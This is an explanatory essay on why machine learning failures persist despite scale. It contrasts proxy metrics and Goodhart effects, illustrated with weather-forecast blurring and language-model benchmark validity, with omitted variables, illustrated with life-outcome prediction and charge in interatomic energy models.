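# Proxy Metrics or Missing Variables: Finding the Cause of Persistent Machine Learning Failure

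## What a persistent failure is and the two causes proposed for it

In machine learning, a computer program learns to make predictions from examples. Developers collect cases with known outcomes, such as photographs tagged with the name of the object they show, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its predictions come close to those outcomes, which produces a model. The model's inputs, also called features, are the information it receives about each case, such as the pixels of a photograph or the answers to a survey. The known outcome is called the label.

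A persistent failure is a prediction task on which models still perform poorly after developers have made them larger, trained them on more data and tried new architectures (ways of arranging the computation). Many hard tasks do not turn out this way. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, models now reach about 99.87% accuracy, and researchers consider the task solved. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) compares ImageNet with the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, which went badly.

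The organisers of the Challenge gave research teams survey data about American children and their families from birth to age 9, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the data held 12,942 features, but the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. The organisers scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is as accurate as predicting the training-data average for every child. Always predicting the average is an example of a null baseline, a predictor that uses no information specific to the case. Across 160 submissions, the best score for grades was 0.19, which means the best model's squared error was about a fifth lower than the null baseline's. The best score was 0.23 for material hardship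 and 0.03 for lay-offs.

The submissions covered the methods available in 2017, so the failure persisted across methods. The Challenge could not show whether it would persist with more data, because every team had data on the same few thousand families. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite a model trained on extensive Danish labour and health records that predicted individual deaths with an accuracy of only about 78%, but they also cite a study of people in their forties in which predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the Challenge's scale. Life outcomes may differ too much in how predictable they are for a single conclusion to cover them all.

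### How a benchmark works

Researchers judge success and failure with a benchmark, a standard test that many groups share. Freiesleben and Zezulka give it four components: a learning problem (what to predict), a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set (more often called the held-out test set), a metric, and a public ranking of the models. Developers fit their models to the training set only, then run them on the evaluation set and use the metric to score the gaps between predictions and labels. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted this format in the late 1980s. It had spent years funding researchers who promised machine translation or object recognition within months or years, with no agreed way to tell whether they had made progress.

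A model's score on held-out cases estimates how it would do on further cases from the same population, provided that the model had no contact with the test cases, the cases are independent draws from that population, and there are enough of them. Long use of a benchmark weakens the first condition, because developers keep the designs that did well on the test set. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, notes that such reuse on its face invalidates the statistical guarantee. The harm can be smaller than the theory allows. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019 by the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order, and the researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the pictures.

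The goal is what the people who set the task want the system to achieve, and nothing described so far connects the score to it. The metric is nearly always a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the goal. In the Challenge, sociologists wanted to know how predictable young people's lives are. For one part of that question, the proxy metric was the squared error in predicting teenagers' self-reported grade averages, and the inputs were survey answers. A mismatch between the goal and the metric is one kind of fault, and a gap in the inputs is another.

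### The two explanations

The first explanation is that a failure persists because the score measures something other than the goal, so years of rising scores bring the goal no closer. Suppose a company wants software to identify the pupils who understand fractions, but scores it on how well it predicts the number of exercises each pupil completes. Larger models predict this number increasingly well, but teachers still find that the pupils the software picks out cannot add a half and a third.

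The second explanation is that a failure persists because the inputs lack a variable that affects the outcome, so no model can take it into account. Suppose a baker wants to predict daily bread sales from the weekday, the weather and the price. The model is scored on loaves sold, which is the right measure. But on some days there is a street market in the square outside, and nobody has recorded which days. A larger model trained on the same three inputs will mispredict sales on market days, just as a smaller one did.

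The two causes need very different remedies. The software company needs a new score, presumably a short test of fractions, and may be able to keep its inputs. The baker should keep the score and get the market calendar. Redesigning the baker's score would be wasted work, as would gathering more facts about each pupil to predict completed exercises. The waste can be large in science. The survey behind the Challenge took 15 years, and a new question in such a survey yields nothing until another set of children has grown up. Freiesleben and Zezulka also point out that wrongly believing lives to be unpredictable would deprive people of help that might have reached them, while wrongly believing them to be predictable would direct public money to algorithms that do not work.

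### Goodhart's law and construct validity

The suspicion that a measure loses its value once people aim at it is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, noticed that whichever measure of money a country targeted, the old relation between that measure and national income soon broke down. In Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, credits his "Problems of Monetary Management" with the first reference to the law. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart calls it a "throwaway line", but some evidence followed. *On Some Recent Developments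 in Monetary Economics*, a discussion paper from the same Australian bank, cites a 1985 comparison of developed economies by Andersen, in which each country's targeted measure of money behaved differently from the untargeted ones. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a narrower definition for machine learning, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Metric gaming is the wider term for any process, in a model, its training or its developers' choices, that raises the proxy metric without serving the goal. It can be unintentional. For example, a developer who tries fifty designs and keeps the one with the best score may be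 gaming the metric.

Goodhart's law is about measures that were once good, but a score can also miss its goal from the start. Psychologists use the term "construct" for a quality, such as intelligence or mathematical ability, that cannot be measured directly. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is said to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces the demand for such validation to Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 work on psychological tests and applies it to AI benchmarks. A consistent score does not establish validity, because, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) observes, a benchmark can return the same number every time while systematically leaving out part of what it is supposed to cover. Weak construct validity seems to be normal in the field. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found at least one weakness in nearly every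 paper, often a missing or contested definition of what was being tested.

The trouble can be as ordinary as a scoring rule. The ImageNet competition counted a prediction as correct if the right label was among the model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, given a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model could guess miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan and earn full marks, while a model that guessed two other breeds of schnauzer and some objects in the street behind the dog would earn none. The choice of questions matters as much as the scoring rule. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) describes benchmarks made up mostly of easy questions, on which two models look nearly tied although one is clearly better on the harder questions that users care about.

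### Omitted variables and confounders

An omitted variable is a quantity that affects the outcome but is missing from the model's inputs, like the baker's market days. A confounder is a variable that affects both an input and the outcome, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. Suppose the baker also cuts prices in the school holidays, when families leave town. Low prices then coincide with low sales, and a model that has the prices but not the holidays will learn to predict low sales whenever bread is cheap. Its predictions may be quite accurate until the baker tries a discount in term time. An omitted variable need not be a confounder. If the market days are unrelated to weekday, weather or price, leaving them out increases the model's error but does not distort its estimate of the effect of price.

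Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families in the Fragile Families data to look for omitted variables. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but reported 1.75. That term he had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother moved him back upstairs and his grades recovered. He had moved to the basement after the surveys at age 9, so no question in them could have captured it. Other gaps were easier to fix. For example, the surveys recorded some answers only in coarse categories and did not cover supportive networks outside the immediate family. The interviews did not reveal a small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall, which can happen when the omitted variable differs from case to case.

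Lundberg and colleagues split a model's error into irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor given a stated set of inputs, and learning error, which is the further error a model makes because it has not found that predictor. The word "irreducible" is misleading because, as Yan and Rahal (2024) insist in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, it holds only relative to the inputs at hand, and new measurements may remove error that no new algorithm could. A bad proxy metric may not show up in either kind of error, since both measure distance from the label, and the label itself may be faulty.

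### Shortcuts and leakage

A good benchmark score can hide a failure when the model has learned a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the benchmark's labels but is not the relation the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many examples, including image classifiers that recognised cows on grass but not on a beach. In a medical example, a model detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among some hospitals' patients than others'. In the vocabulary above, the hospital was a confounder, because it determined the token and was associated with the rate of disease.

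An ordinary held-out test cannot expose such a shortcut, because the test scans come from the same hospitals as the training scans. Exposing it requires testing in a different setting, where the data can shift in more than one way. An input shift is a change in which inputs occur, as when a new hospital treats older patients. A relation shift is a change in what the same inputs imply about the outcome, as when a token that once appeared with many cases of pneumonia now appears with few. Geirhos and colleagues add that shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude, so they plausibly contribute to failures that persist at larger scale.

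Leakage is a cruder error, in which information about the test answers reaches the model through its training data or inputs. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) gathered reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those claims failed to reproduce because of leakage, and the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. Leakage can hide a persistent failure for years by making the problem look solved, but it does not cause the failure.

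### Rival causes

A failure may also persist for reasons that involve neither the metric nor a missing variable, and the simplest is too little data. A failure can meet the definition of persistent and still have this cause, because a field can double a dataset that needed to grow a hundredfold. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the features outnumbered the training cases by about six to one, and at that ratio a model easily fits patterns that occur in the sample only by chance.

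Poor representation of the inputs is harder to tell from an omitted variable. The information is present, but the model cannot easily extract it. For example, the baker might have recorded the number of days since the shop opened and left the model to work out the weekdays. Yan and Rahal note that reframing a variable can improve predictions without any new information. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of foundation models (large general-purpose models) as substitutes for specialised ones, sorts recurring failures by whether the likely cure is more scale, a different representation, or the return of a specialised computation. One of these failures is sensitivity to the order of the inputs. It has formal as well as empirical grounds, so a larger model of the same design may not cure it.

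Labels can also be wrong. Training on noisy labels teaches the model errors, and testing on them lowers its score, since even a perfect predictor will disagree with a mistaken label. The noise ceiling is the best score possible given the measurement noise in the labels, and researchers usually estimate it by measuring the same cases more than once. A model that has reached the ceiling looks stuck because its score can't improve any further on those labels.

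Finally, faulty optimisation means that the training procedure settles on poor values for the model's internal numbers when it could have found much better ones. One hint of this is a large model that does badly even on its training examples.

Several of these causes can operate at once. Freiesleben and Zezulka leave open that the Fragile Families scores could be due to a sample too small for so many features, unmeasured relevant features, or a badly specified target. Chance is another source of error, and Yan and Rahal doubt that anyone can know how much it contributes until all the other sources have been removed.

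## How a proxy metric keeps a failure in place

A proxy metric does lasting harm when people use it to choose between models. Machine learning developers do this at two points. During training, they adjust the model to reduce a loss function, which is a formula for the gap between the predictions and the labels. After training, they compare models on a benchmark, keep the one that scores best and base the next designs on it. The loss function and the benchmark's metric may be the same formula, and either can differ from the goal.

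In the fractions example, the company wants software that finds pupils who understand fractions, but scores it on how well it predicts the number of exercises each pupil completes. At first, designs that score better also find the right pupils better, because pupils who understand nothing tend to give up early. Then a new design adds login times, which help to predict completed exercises but have nothing to do with fractions. This design gets the best score, so all of next year's designs start from it. The score keeps rising while the software gets no better at finding the right pupils, and the software may get worse if login times displace the wrong answers that did reveal confusion. A rival design that was better at spotting understanding but slightly worse at predicting exercises lost the comparison, and nobody developed it further. The company will keep discarding designs like that one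 as long as it uses this score.

*Measuring what Matters* describes a similar process in language-model benchmarks. When many groups try to raise their scores on a popular benchmark, the new techniques become specialized to it, even if every developer acts in good faith.

### Four Goodhart effects

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

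The regressional effect needs nothing more than measurement error. Suppose a design's benchmark score M is its true quality G plus noise N:

M = G + N

Let G and N be independent, each with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and an average of zero. The variance of M is then Var(G) + Var(N), and the covariance of G with M is Var(G), because the noise is unrelated to quality. For normal variables, the expected value of G at a given score m lies on a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance of M:

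E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(N))

The fraction is below 1 whenever there is any noise, so a design with a high score is on average worse than its score. If quality and noise both have a variance of 1, then on average half of any high score is luck. A developer who tries 50 designs and keeps the one with the highest score can expect a score of about 3.2 and a true quality of about 1.6. With 1,000 designs, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. True quality still improves in this model, but only half as fast as the score. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric.

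The extremal effect can make the goal fall as the proxy rises. Suppose an engineer trains a simple model to predict the strength of concrete from the amount of cement, using ordinary mixes in which more cement meant stronger concrete. Her search for the mix with the highest predicted strength leads to amounts far outside the ordinary range, where adding cement may weaken the concrete. Manheim and Garrabrant give underfitting as the usual form of this effect in machine learning, where a simple curve fits the observed data well because the terms it leaves out are small there, but selection then moves to a region where those terms are large.

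In the causal Goodhart effect, the developer's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. Language models that do well on multiple-choice science questions also tend to answer open questions well, since both depend on knowing science. If a developer trains a model to eliminate implausible options, its multiple-choice score rises without any gain in knowledge, so the score becomes a poorer guide to how well it answers open questions. Causal models of Goodhart's law formalize this difference between selecting models with high scores and intervening to raise a score.

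The adversarial effect involves someone else with different aims. Suppose buyers choose language models from a public ranking. A company that knows this can train many variants, test them privately on similar questions and submit whichever scores highest. The ranking may have been an adequate metric for buyers before the company began using it to select variants. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to the story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

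### Why squared error blurs weather forecasts

Weather forecasting is an unusually clear case because the damage follows from the metric's formula and researchers have tried changing it. Since 2023, machine-learned models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast have matched or beaten the leading physics-based forecasts at ranges of up to ten days. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at two recent times, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. But these models produce maps that are too smooth. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Storm Eunice in February 2022. At a range of three and a half days, GraphCast predicted a storm that was too weak and too spread out.

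The models' developers had mostly trained them to reduce mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between forecast and outcome. Let Y be an outcome that nobody can know in advance, such as tomorrow's rain at one place, and let a be the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − a)²] = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − a)²

The forecast has no influence on the first part, and the second is zero when a equals E[Y]. The best forecast under squared error is therefore the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that remain possible given the inputs. (Models of genetic changes can likewise score well by predicting the average cell.)

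The average of several possible weather maps is often a map of weather that never occurs. Suppose one unit of rain will fall at either Ashby or Barton, with equal probability, and the other town will stay dry. Each forecast is scored by its squared error, summed over the two towns. A forecast of one unit at Ashby and none at Barton has an error of 0 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong, because it is then off by one unit at each town. Its expected error is 1. A forecast of half a unit at both towns is off by half a unit at each, whatever happens, so its error is always 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. That is half the expected error of the first forecast, although the second describes an event that cannot happen. Even a forecast of no rain at either town, which is certain to be wrong, has an error of 1, equal to the first forecast's expected error.

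Meteorologists call this the double penalty, because a forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalized both there and where the storm actually occurs. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score* (2026) notes that blurring a forecast can improve its squared error while making it less realistic. The problem is older than machine learning, but it was only a nuisance for people comparing physics-based forecasts until squared error became a loss function and began to shape the forecasts themselves.

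Subich and colleagues extend the argument from two towns to the whole map. They split the weather into patterns of different sizes, from waves thousands of kilometres long to small local features. Suppose the real pattern at some size has a typical strength of 1, the forecast pattern has strength s, and the correlation between them is r. The expected squared error is s² + 1 − 2sr, which is lowest when s equals r. If the model's small features can reach a correlation of only 0.5 with the real ones, it minimises the error by drawing them at half their real strength. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, and all features are harder to predict further ahead, so the forecast loses its fine detail first and loses more of it each day. When the researchers tracked a coarse version of GraphCast during training, the strength of features about 400 km across stayed close to the correlation,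 roughly as the formula implies.

Changing the architecture does not remove the blur. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten AI weather models of very different designs and found that every one trained on squared error lost energy at fine scales. The models also shared about half of their error variance at day 1 and about 60% at day 5. The researchers take this as evidence that the loss function, data and training matter more than the architecture. The shared errors are weaker evidence for the loss function in particular, since models may also make the same errors because they learned from the same historical record or because some weather is unpredictable.

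The blur also depends on that unpredictability. If the inputs showed that the rain would fall at Ashby, the conditional mean would be a sharp forecast. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) points out that weather observations are only partial, so unobserved factors can strongly influence what happens next. Squared error makes the model average over the resulting uncertainty.

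### What happened when researchers changed the loss

Subich and colleagues changed the loss and kept everything else as close to the original as they could. For patterns of each size, they split squared error into a penalty for the wrong strength and a penalty for the wrong position. In ordinary squared error, the position penalty shrinks as the forecast pattern gets weaker, so a model can lower its loss by weakening a storm it cannot place. In their version, the position penalty depends on the strength of the forecast pattern or the real one, whichever is greater, which removes that benefit. For any given correlation between the two patterns, the loss is now lowest when the forecast pattern is as strong as the real one.

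They then retrained the published GraphCast model on this loss, using the same inputs and a dataset its developers had already used to train it. This took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, whereas training a model of this size from scratch takes about a year. They tested the result on the weather of 2022. In five-day forecasts, the original model had lost a quarter of the real energy in features about 1,250 km across. The researchers treated this as its effective resolution, the finest scale at which its forecasts were realistic. They put the retrained model's effective resolution at 160 km, but they used a different cutoff. The retrained model does not lose energy at fine scales, so its limit is the scale at which it starts to produce too much detail. The improvement is large, but the ratio of nearly eight to one is not a like-for-like comparison.

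Forecasts of tropical cyclones also improved. The original GraphCast made cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer range. The retrained model made them about as strong as they appear in its training data, which itself slightly understates their strength. To check whether extra training alone had sharpened the forecasts, the researchers repeated the retraining with ordinary squared error, and that model's forecasts stayed blurred. However, the new loss made short-range predictions of rain and snow worse, probably because rain is patchy and can't be negative, so it doesn't break down neatly into waves.

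Other groups replaced the single forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that should cover the range of possible outcomes. Many of them train on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. At each place, the CRPS is the average distance between the ensemble's members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. For the same average error, an ensemble whose members differ more therefore gets a lower score. The table gives the expected scores for the two towns, added together. The last two rows use a large ensemble, and squared error is calculated from each ensemble's average.

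| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Rain at Ashby only | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half a unit at both towns | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half the members have rain at Ashby only, half at Barton only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the members have rain at both towns, half at neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The CRPS is a better proxy metric than squared error because it ranks the ensemble in the third row, which describes the situation correctly, above the blurred forecast. But it ranks the ensemble in the last row equally high, although none of that ensemble's members could ever come true. The CRPS assesses each town separately, so it does not account for the fact that rain in one means a dry day in the other. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) makes the same point about real models, whose ensembles can be accurate at every location and still be inconsistent as whole maps.

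Models trained on the CRPS do well. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) reports that such a model from ECMWF, the European weather centre, outperformed the centre's physics-based ensemble for most variables at ranges of up to about two weeks. Alet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model called FGN on the CRPS at individual locations and report that it clearly beat GenCast, the company's previous best. In most cases they examined, the values at different locations in FGN's maps were also more consistent with each other, even though the loss did not require this. They attribute this to the design, in which one short list of random numbers varies the entire map at once and so pushes distant places to vary together. However, FGN is a much larger model than GenCast, and GenCast already produced ensembles, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the loss function alone.

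ECMWF researchers have examined fine detail directly. *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel, 2025) used a loss that scores forecasts separately at several spatial scales, and obtained more realistic small-scale variation without any loss of skill. A preliminary study, *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield, 2026), compared twelve losses. The ordinary CRPS constrained small features poorly, and every loss that took account of scale improved them. The weight given to each scale mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In a separate test of three losses, the usual measures of forecast skill were broadly similar, but the researchers had moved those forecasts to a coarser grid before scoring them, so the measures could hardly have registered fine detail. They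 used small models and short training runs, and they caution that larger models might narrow the differences between losses.

### How language-model benchmarks compare

Meteorologists could recognise the blur because they can compare a forecast with a map of what happened. Language-model benchmarks are often meant to measure constructs such as reasoning or harmlessness, and a mismatch between the score and the construct is harder to see. The 2025 review *Measuring what Matters* shows that benchmark makers rarely check for one.

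Its 29 expert reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, three covered from 2018 to 2024 and three from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. The team checked a language model's judgements against human ones on a sample of 50, then used the model to screen out irrelevant papers. The reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers drew from it. Second reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers. Agreement between first and second reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate, so the percentages below are approximate.

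About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 41% used at least some artificial ones. About 12% took all their questions from readily available datasets, which can distort a test. For example, a no-calculator exam uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and just over half offered any evidence of construct validity.

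The most relevant count in the review is of papers that compared benchmark results with results from a more realistic setting, such as a medical exam score with performance in helping doctors. The main text gives the share as 31.2%, but the detailed counts list only 23 such papers, about 5%. The larger figure appears to include another 119 papers whose benchmarks the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Most of the papers that introduced these benchmarks therefore give no direct evidence about whether a higher score means a more useful model.

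The review of benchmark design shows that the conditions for a Goodhart effect are common, but it did not follow any benchmark over time to see whether years of selection had harmed the goal. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review. Some effects of scoring are easier to trace. For example, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing.

### Signs that the metric is at fault

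If a proxy metric is keeping a failure in place, the ranking of models should change when researchers use a measure closer to the goal, as it did in the weather case. Besides their main model, Subich and colleagues trained a version of GraphCast on absolute error, the size of the gap between forecast and outcome. This version still blurred fine detail. Yet when the researchers grouped forecasts with different starting times into makeshift ensembles and scored them by the CRPS, it came first in 8 of 12 comparisons and the sharper main model came first in the other 4, so anyone choosing by the CRPS would usually have picked the blurrier model. Garg and colleagues likewise found that two standard measures, squared error and the correlation between predicted and observed departures from normal weather, ranked their ten models differently at some ranges.

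A change in ranking is weak evidence by itself. Models that are nearly tied can swap places by chance, and some of the gaps here were tiny. At five days, the two retrained models' CRPS for temperature differed by 0.001 degrees. Two metrics can also give different rankings when both are poor.

Retraining provides stronger evidence. If the metric is the cause, retraining the same model on a better target should reduce the failure without any new inputs, while the same amount of extra training on the old target should not. The GraphCast experiment found both results for missing fine detail. For tropical cyclones, it compared only the original model with the one retrained on the new loss. The retrained model predicted more realistic cyclone strength but placed the cyclones about as well as the original did, so the remaining position errors need another explanation, such as gaps in the model's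 initial data about the atmosphere.

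## How an omitted variable keeps a failure in place

Position errors like GraphCast's, which remain after researchers have fixed the loss function, may occur because the model's inputs lack relevant information. A little algebra shows why larger models and datasets don't remove such errors.

### The error that a missing variable adds

Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the outcome and f(X) for the model's prediction. Let m(X) be the conditional mean, which is the best prediction from X under squared error. The gap between outcome and prediction then has two parts:

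Y − f(X) = [Y − m(X)] + [m(X) − f(X)]

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus a cross term, 2[Y − m(X)][m(X) − f(X)]. Among cases with the same inputs, m(X) − f(X) is a fixed number and Y − m(X) averages zero, so the cross term averages zero too. That leaves

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − m(X))²] + E[(m(X) − f(X))²]

The term E[(Y − m(X))²] is the irreducible error, which is the same for every model that uses these inputs. The term E[(m(X) − f(X))²] is the learning error.

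Now let Z be an omitted variable, and let g(X, Z) be the best prediction from X and Z together. Someone who knew Z but ignored it could do no better than m(X), so the same algebra applies with m(X) in the place of the model's prediction:

E[(Y − m(X))²] = E[(Y − g(X, Z))²] + E[(g(X, Z) − m(X))²]

The last term is the part of the irreducible error that Z would remove. The rest is noise relative to X and Z.

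Suppose the baker has no record of market days. On dry Saturdays at the usual price, he sells an average of 200 loaves without a market and 260 with one, and half of these Saturdays are market days. Other chance variation in sales has a variance of 100. Without the market calendar, his best prediction is 230 loaves. This is always 30 loaves away from the right average, so the missing calendar adds 30² = 900 to the expected squared error. A small model that has learned the pattern imperfectly predicts 220, which adds a learning error of 10² = 100.

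| Model | Learning error | Error from the missing calendar | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 | 900 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Large model | 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Large model with the calendar | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The large model already predicts as well as its inputs allow, and the total has fallen by only 9%. More data would not help either. Another ten years of records would let the baker estimate the figure of 230 more precisely, but sales would still average 200 loaves on half of those Saturdays and 260 on the other half. A larger model can compute more complicated functions of the weekday, weather and price, but it would still make the same prediction for two Saturdays that look identical in the records.

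This argument assumes that Z cannot be inferred from the records. If the market came every other week and the baker had written down the dates, the model would be failing to represent a pattern in the records, and a larger model might fix that.

### When the missing variable is a confounder

Unlike the market days, a confounder distorts what a model learns about its other inputs. Suppose the outcome depends on one input and one omitted variable:

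Y = bX + cZ + noise

Suppose also that Z tends to rise or fall with X, so that Z = dX + remainder, where neither the remainder nor the noise is related to X. The number d is the slope of Z on X. Substituting for Z gives

Y = (b + c·d)X + (c × remainder + noise)

A model that receives only X will therefore learn the slope b + c·d instead of b. Statisticians call the extra term, c·d, omitted-variable bias. It disappears if Z has no effect on the outcome (c = 0) or no association with the input (d = 0).

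For example, let Y be a field's crop yield, X the fertiliser it receives and Z the quality of its soil, each measured as a departure from the local average. Let b = 1 and c = 2. In one region, farmers with good soil can afford more fertiliser, so d = 0.5, and a model given only X learns a slope of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. In another region, farmers put most of their fertiliser on poor soil, so d = −0.5. The right slope there is 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, so the amount of fertiliser does not help predict the yield.

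Let X, Z and the noise each have a variance of 1 in both regions. In the home region, yields have a variance of 8 and the model's expected squared error is 4, half the null baseline's. In the other region, yields have a variance of 4 and the model's expected squared error is 8, twice the baseline's. Because this is a pure relation shift, the amounts of fertiliser have the same distribution in both regions, and a developer who checked only the inputs would have no warning.

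A held-out test at home would not reveal this, since 2 is the best slope for predicting yields there, where fertiliser use is also a clue to soil quality. A developer who replaced the slope with 1, the true effect of fertiliser, would see the error at home rise from 4 to 5 and would probably undo the change. But a farmer deciding whether to buy more fertiliser needs the slope of 1 in either region, since buying fertiliser doesn't improve the soil. A model that omits a confounder can therefore stay accurate until the setting changes or someone acts on the prediction.

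### Energy models that lacked the charge

In chemistry, researchers have identified the missing variable and supplied it. Chemists simulate molecules by calculating the energy of one arrangement of atoms after another. Density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method, is reliable for many systems but too slow for large ones, so researchers train neural networks to predict DFT energies from the atoms' elements and positions. In a common design from 2007, a network assigns each atom an energy based on its neighbours within a cutoff distance, and the program adds up these energies.

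The energy also depends on the number of electrons, and so on the total electric charge. In *A Fourth-Generation High-Dimensional Neural Network Potential with Accurate Electrostatics*, Ko, Finkler and colleagues (2020) tested models with and without the total charge on a cluster of three silver atoms. Every atom's neighbourhood included the whole cluster, so the cutoff excluded no atoms. They trained both models on about 10,000 calculations that covered a positively and a negatively charged version of the cluster. The model that received only elements and positions had energy errors of 2.017 electronvolts (eV) per atom for the positive cluster and 0.605 for the negative one. The model that also received the total charge had errors of about 0.0003 and 0.0012 eV. The model without the charge also predicted the same most stable shape for both clusters, and it matched neither of the shapes given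 by DFT.

The better model also had an extra step that distributes the charge among the atoms, so the charge input was not the only difference between the models. But no model could have succeeded without that input, because the same arrangement of atoms has two different energies depending on the charge.

A model's design can also exclude information that the dataset contains. In another test, Ko and colleagues placed two gold atoms on a slab of magnesium oxide, with or without three aluminium atoms buried more than 10 ångströms (a billionth of a metre) away. According to DFT, the gold pair needs 929 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) more energy to lie flat than to stand upright on the pure slab, but about 3 meV less on the slab with aluminium. The older design gave 375 meV in both cases because the aluminium atoms, though recorded in the dataset, lay outside the cutoff for the gold atoms.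 The newer design gave 975 meV for the pure slab and −41 meV for the slab with aluminium.

A good average score can hide this fault. Two sodium chloride clusters were identical except that one had an extra, distant sodium atom. The older design's energy predictions were off by only about 1 meV per atom, typical of the best models at the time. Yet it predicted the same resting position for another sodium atom in both clusters, when the true positions were more than 0.1 ångström apart.

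Current models take charge as an input. *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models* (2025) describes more than 100 million DFT calculations on molecules with total charges from −10 to +10 and various spin states, which differ in how many electrons are unpaired. The same arrangement of atoms often appears with different charges or spins, so every baseline model takes both quantities as inputs. *Multi-fidelity Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials for Charged Point Defects* (2026) also adds charge as an input, for crystals that contain a defect. Far from the defect, an atom's surroundings are nearly identical whatever the charge, although the total energy differs.

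*Importance of Configurational Charge Ordering for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports a better-controlled comparison, on materials in which some iron atoms have lost two electrons and others three. The researchers trained each of three existing architectures twice, once with a single label for all iron atoms and once with a separate label for each charge. Errors were lower with separate labels in all three. Some of the improvement may have come from better representation, since an iron atom's distance from its neighbours already partly indicates its charge.

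Even with charge and spin supplied, the OMol25 models had errors of roughly 6 to 10 kcal/mol in the energy difference between spin states of the same arrangement of atoms, while chemists usually aim for about 1. Training on the full dataset instead of about 4 million examples reduced these errors by 18% to 34%, depending on the model, and larger models reduced them by only about 25%. In principle, the elements, positions, charge and spin should determine the calculated energy, so most of the remaining error is probably learning error. The OMol25 paper acknowledges that a model given only the total charge and spin may not be able to work out where in the molecule they are.

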